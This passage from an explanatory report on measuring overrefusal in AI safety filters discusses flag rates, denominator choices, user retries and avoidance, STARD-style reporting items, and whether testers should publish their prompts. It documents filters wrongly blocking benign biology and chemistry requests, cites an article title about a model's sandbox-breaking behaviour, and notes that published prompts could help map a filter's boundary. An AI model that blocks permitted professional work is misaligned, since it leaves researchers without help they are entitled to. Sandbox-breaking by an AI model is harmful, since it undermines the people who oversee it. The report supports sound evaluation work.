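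The latest relative figure is from November, when Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. This figure can be combined with September's 60% to give an 82% fall in blocks since launch only if both figures count the same kind of block on the same kind of traffic. September's figure covers cybersecurity interventions in one product.

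### Low averages and blocked fields

A filter can have a low flag rate and still make a product useless for one profession. If biology requests make up 1% of traffic and the filter blocks 95% of them, along with 0.05% of other requests, the overall flag rate is 1.0%.

Fable 5 came close to this at launch. Anthropic's developer guide described a fallback on "every topic related to biology and cybersecurity", while fewer than 5% of sessions had any fallback. Both can be true only if few sessions involved those topics. If 95% of biology sessions had a fallback, then biology sessions made up at most about 5.3% of the total. There was the same contrast between biology and mathematics in the June exam-question test, and Fable 5's hidden safeguards for AI development were even more concentrated.

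Sharma and colleagues measured the concentration directly for their chemical-weapons filter:

| Requests | Blocks or added refusals |
|---|---|
| All Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points added |
| Chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4 points added |
| Chemistry questions in MMLU | 1.50% blocked |
| Chemistry questions in GPQA | 26.05% blocked |

MMLU covers school and college material, while GPQA contains questions that experts wrote to be hard even for other skilled people with internet access. The questions in both are presumably benign, so the last two figures are close to true false positive rates. The filter blocked advanced chemistry questions about 17 times as often as the easier ones. A chemist who relied on the 0.38 figure would therefore badly underestimate how often the filter would block their questions, and a chemistry teacher who relied on the 26% figure would badly overestimate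 it.

Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, and concluded that the mistakes came from limited capability rather than a flaw in the approach. This is encouraging for later filters, but greater capability won't help with questions that a company blocks on purpose.

Even when a company reports false positives by category, the choice of denominator can hide a high rate of wrongful blocking in one field. As of September 2026, the Fable help page lists biology, distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor) and frontier AI development as the categories with the lowest false positive rates. The page doesn't specify the denominator. If Anthropic divides by all benign traffic, biology could be on that list mainly because few people ask about it. If benign biology questions made up 1% of that traffic, a filter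 that wrongly blocked a tenth of them would have a false positive rate of only 0.1%. Anthropic could easily calculate the rate among biology questions alone, because it can sort its own traffic by topic.

### When users adapt

People change what they send once a filter starts blocking them, so the flag rate partly depends on what the filter has already blocked. No published measurements of this effect seem to exist for AI filters, but even simple cases show that it could substantially raise or lower the flag rate.

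Retries raise the flag rate even when users ask no new questions. Anthropic advises users who get blocked to edit the message and try again. If 190 of 10,000 requests get blocked, the flag rate is 1.9%. If each of those users then retries once and half of the retries get blocked too, the logs contain 285 blocks in 10,190 requests, or 2.8%.

Avoidance lowers the flag rate and is harder to detect. Suppose the original 190 blocks all came from 200 biology questions. After a few weeks, the biologists take most of their questions elsewhere and send only 50, of which the filter blocks 48. The flag rate falls to about 0.5%, which would look like an improvement to a company that watched only that rate, even though the filter is as strict as before and serves biologists worse.

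Special access programmes can also lower the flag rate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity to apply for Mythos instead. When an organisation switches, its blocked requests no longer count in Fable's traffic. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 requests come from biologists, and that the filter blocks 60% of theirs and 0.1% of everyone else's. The flag rate is 0.70%. If half of the biologists switch to Mythos, it falls to 0.40% with no change to the filter. Those who switched are better off, unlike the users who gave up in the previous example, but we can't tell the two groups apart from the flag rate.

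Shadow deployment avoids these effects during the test because users never encounter the new filter's decisions. The test therefore can't predict the flag rate after launch, when users start to retry, reword and leave. To separate a change in the filter from a change in its users, a company can run the old filter in shadow on current traffic. If the old filter flagged 2% of requests in June but would flag only 1% in September, and the new filter flags 0.4% of the same September requests, then the drop from 2% to 1% is due to the traffic and the drop from 1% to 0.4% is due to the filter. This comparison leaves out the requests that users no longer send. To include those, the company would need to replay requests from before the first filter launched, or ask the people who left.

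## What a report should state

Several company figures in the last section were hard to interpret because the announcements left out a denominator, a starting rate or a date. Academic papers have gaps too. Arawjo writes that only 16% of the benchmark papers reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) report any statistics. For that review, 29 experts examined 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences up to 2024.

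The original finding is slightly narrower. In 16.0% of the papers, the researchers "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results", so a paper that reported a standard deviation but never used it in a comparison could be counted in the other 84%. The figure is approximate, because reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately across all the questions (kappa 0.52). *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the finding doesn't mean every reported difference is noise.

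Uncertainty intervals alone would not have fixed many of these benchmarks, because only 17.1% drew any of their items at random and 12.3% used only data that was easy to get.

### Guidance for AI evaluations

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a voluntary draft guideline that the US standards agency released for comment in January 2026. One of the guideline's three parts covers analysis and reporting. According to Arawjo, the draft asks for confidence intervals but doesn't recommend a method for small samples.

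A second NIST document, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. The hospital in the earlier example, which cared only about its own 50 standard questions, would need only the first. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population, so a report has to make clear which kind of performance it describes.

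The Canadian AI Safety Institute's advice applies more directly to overrefusal. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from July 2026, recommends reporting the test's purpose and method, the system's version and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. It warns that a model judge counting refusals can make systematic errors, and recommends human spot checks. In its worked example, 83 successes in 100 tasks have a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. The post doesn't state how the interval was calculated, but the numbers match the Wilson formula, not the Wald formula.

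None of this guidance is specifically about refusals, and *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) puts refusal testing out of scope. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote it for outside evaluators. It says that an evaluator trying to find the upper limit of a model's abilities may need to adjust the prompts between runs to reduce refusals. Doing that in an overrefusal study would remove some of the refusals the study is meant to count. The document's advice to record every change to the protocol, with the reason and the effect on the results, still applies.

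### Rules for diagnostic tests

A safety filter is a screening test for requests, so the reporting rules for medical tests fit it better than most AI guidance does. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 essential items to report in a study of a diagnostic test's accuracy. Many of them apply to filters if we replace patients with prompts and disease with a policy violation.

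STARD includes items on where and when the researchers found their patients, and whether they took a consecutive, random or convenience series. The equivalent for a filter is the source of the prompts. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* lists other items specific to test accuracy, including the reference standard (here, the policy and the experts behind the "benign" labels), the cut-off for a positive result, whether the test's readers were masked, and the handling of missing data. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* describes STARD's flow diagram, which shows how many patients the researchers excluded at each stage and why. A tester can draw the same diagram for prompts.

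A report that follows STARD also includes a table of test results against the reference standard. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* explains that a single performance figure can depend on the mix of sick and healthy patients as well as on the test. An outsider who sends only benign requests can fill in just half of the table.

An outside tester can't satisfy other STARD items because the filter's workings are hidden. STARD requires a description of the test detailed enough for others to repeat it, but the tester can give only the product, date, account and settings. The tester can define what counts as a block but doesn't know the score at which the filter blocks. Two of STARD's background assumptions also fail. One is that a test's result doesn't depend on who sends the sample, but a filter may respond to an account's history. The other is that the test's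 maker can't redefine the condition being tested for, but an AI company writes the policy that its filter enforces.

The guideline's AI extension widens the gap. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets minimum criteria for studies of AI-based tests. *AUDIT-AI*, one study's completed checklist, puts the total at 40 items, 14 of them new. The new items cover topics such as data origin, annotation, algorithm development and fairness, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*. An outsider can document the origin and labelling of their own prompts and test whether the filter treats two languages differently, but can't describe how the company trained it. A company that publishes a false positive rate for its own filter can describe the training,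 and should.

A checklist helps only if people follow it. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 ultrasound studies, which reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. Making the guideline mandatory may help. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* compared 39 radiology articles from 2015 with 27 from 2019. The share that described how they selected patients rose from 56% to 93%, but the share that gave the setting, location and dates rose only from 56% to 63%. Other changes during those four years may explain some of the improvement.

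### What to include, and why

The table adapts these guidelines to an overrefusal test.

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Filter, product and dates | Readers apply a rate from June to a filter that the company retrained in August. |
| Account type and history | A verified laboratory's low rate passes for what a new customer would see. |
| Target population | Readers take a rate for exam questions as the rate for a hospital. |
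| Policy behind the "benign" labels | Blocks that correctly follow the company's policy count as errors. |
| Source and selection of prompts | Prompts that some model has already refused produce an inflated rate. |
| Strata and weights | The tester can raise the overall rate by sending more prompts on the most-blocked topic. |
| Definition of a block | The tester can lower the rate by ignoring fallbacks, or raise it by counting rate-limit errors. |
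| Raw counts in each stratum | "0% of chemistry questions" may mean 0 of 5, which is compatible with a true rate of 43%. |
| Distinct prompts and repeats | 24 prompts sent five times each look like 120 independent results. If repeats have a correlation of 0.9, they are worth about 26. |
| Interval method | A zero-width Wald interval looks like proof that the filter never blocks. |
| Stopping rule | A critic can stop right after a block, and a company can keep testing until the rate dips. |
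| Refusal judge and its accuracy | A judge that mistakes 2% of answers for refusals adds two or three false ones to 120 responses. |
| Exclusions and failed runs | A script that drops errors also drops the blocks that arrive as errors. |
| Detection rate on harmful requests | A filter that never blocks anything gets a perfect score. |
| Who ran and paid for the test | Readers can't allow for a company's or a competitor's interest in the result. |

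The raw counts are probably the most valuable item, because readers can use them to make up for other omissions by applying their own weights, computing a different interval or starting from a different prior. Readers can't reconstruct a stopping rule or a list of exclusions from the counts, so the tester should write down the stopping and exclusion rules before sending the first query.

The detection rate is the hardest item for an outsider to supply, since they can lose their account for sending harmful requests. Using the company's figure is risky if it comes from an earlier version of the filter. If the company has since loosened the filter, both the false positive rate and the detection rate would be lower, and a report that pairs the new false positive rate with the old detection rate would describe a filter that never existed. It is better to leave the detection rate blank and say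 so.

### One result, reported twice

Here is a report of about 150 words on an invented study:

> From 2 to 4 November 2026, we sent 120 benign questions to Model X through a new, unverified API account. The sample represents benign questions from staff at one veterinary college. We drew 126 questions at random, by topic, from the college's October log, and two vets excluded six microbiology questions that the company's published policy restricts. We fixed the sample size in advance and sent each question once, in a new conversation. We counted any refusal code or switch to another model as a block. The filter blocked 0 of 60 general questions (70% of benign traffic), 2 of 40 clinical questions (25%) and 9 of 20 microbiology questions (5%). The weighted false positive rate is 3.5% (95% combined Wilson interval: 2.2% to 8.7%). No runs failed. One of us read the other 109 responses and found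 no refusals. We sent no harmful requests, so we don't know the detection rate. The college paid for the test.

And here is a weak version of the same result:

> We tested Model X's safety filter on 120 harmless prompts. It refused 9.2% of them, so nearly one in ten legitimate requests gets blocked.

The weak version's figure of 9.2% is correct for 11 of 120, but its conclusion is wrong for the college because microbiology made up a sixth of the test and only a twentieth of the traffic. If the testers had sent 20 general and 60 microbiology questions instead, the same filter would have blocked about 24% of the prompts. Adding an interval to the weak version wouldn't help, because the Wilson interval for 11 in 120 starts at 5.2%, well above the weighted estimate of 3.5%.

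The 9.2% figure is also misleading for the college's microbiologists, but for them it is too low. The full report shows that the filter blocked 45% of questions like theirs, with an interval of 26% to 66%.

The full report also lets a sceptic test its choices, such as the vets' exclusion of six microbiology questions. With those questions put back and the same weights, the overall rate would be 4.1% if the filter blocks all six and 3.0% if it blocks none, so excluding them hardly changes the estimate. The general questions create more uncertainty. Finding no blocks in 60 of them is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%, and because they make up 70% of the traffic, this accounts for most of the gap between 3.5% and 8.7%. To narrow the interval, the college should send more general questions, which are also the cheapest to label.

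### Should testers publish their prompts?

Readers of the veterinary report still have to trust that the questions were benign. If the testers published all 120 with their outcomes, anyone could check the labels, look for near-copies and rerun the test after the company's next update. The company could also find out which blocks were errors and which followed its policy. If the questions aren't published, the company can dismiss an unwelcome result by suggesting that they weren't as harmless as claimed.

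The main argument against publishing the list is that it helps people map the filter's boundary. Two nearly identical prompts, one blocked and one answered, show which words trigger the filter. An attacker could learn this directly, since 120 short questions cost only about $10, but those queries might draw a warning or a suspension, while reading a published list would not. A list of 120 ordinary questions would probably help an attacker only slightly. Thousands of prompts close to the boundary could help substantially, and some dual-use prompts contain sensitive information themselves.

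Publishing the prompts can also spoil the test, since a company may train its filter on them. The Canadian guidance notes that developers can generate new training data from a released test set, so testers would have to withhold a large part of it to reduce the risk much, though it gives no exact share. The UK AI Security Institute lists what evaluators should and shouldn't share as an open question from discussions between the International Network's members and the AI industry.

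The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information about biology evaluations into what the public may see, what only trusted experts may see, and what stays private. It allows wider sharing only when there is high confidence that this won't create hazards. That rule is sensible for a test that asks a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but it would be too strict for overrefusal, because evidence of a filter's mistakes would stay private until someone showed that releasing it was safe. The Forum also represents AI companies, which have an interest in how such evidence circulates. For benign prompts, the better default is to publish unless a prompt poses a specific risk.

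When some prompts pose a risk, the tester can release the outcomes without the text. A file with one row per prompt would give its topic, the experts' labels and the result of each run. Readers could then change the weights, estimate the correlation between repeats and, if two filters saw the same prompts, run McNemar's test. Hu goes further and releases every model's decisions and confidence scores with the exact item lists, which is easier when the prompts come from public benchmarks. Readers can't check the labels without the text. Synthetic examples, which the Canadian guidance suggests for sensitive datasets, give some idea of the prompts, but readers have to trust that the examples are typical.

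Testers can also publish a random half of the prompts and keep the rest private to detect training on the published ones. This works poorly for small tests. Suppose the veterinary testers publish 60 questions, and a later version of the filter blocks none of those but 5 of the 60 they kept. Fisher's exact test gives a P-value of 0.057, so even this difference could be due to chance.

The tester can also give the full set to an independent auditor, who relabels a sample and reruns some of the queries. The Canadian guidance names governments, designated evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies as possible recipients of sensitive material. The tester can publish a cryptographic hash of the file on the day of the test to show later that nobody has swapped the prompts. A hash is a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone edits it.

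The veterinary testers could combine these options by publishing the general and clinical questions with private details removed, releasing outcomes for all 120 questions, and sending the microbiology questions to an auditor. Nine of the 11 blocks were on microbiology questions, so the auditor should check the labels on all 20 of those questions rather than a sample.
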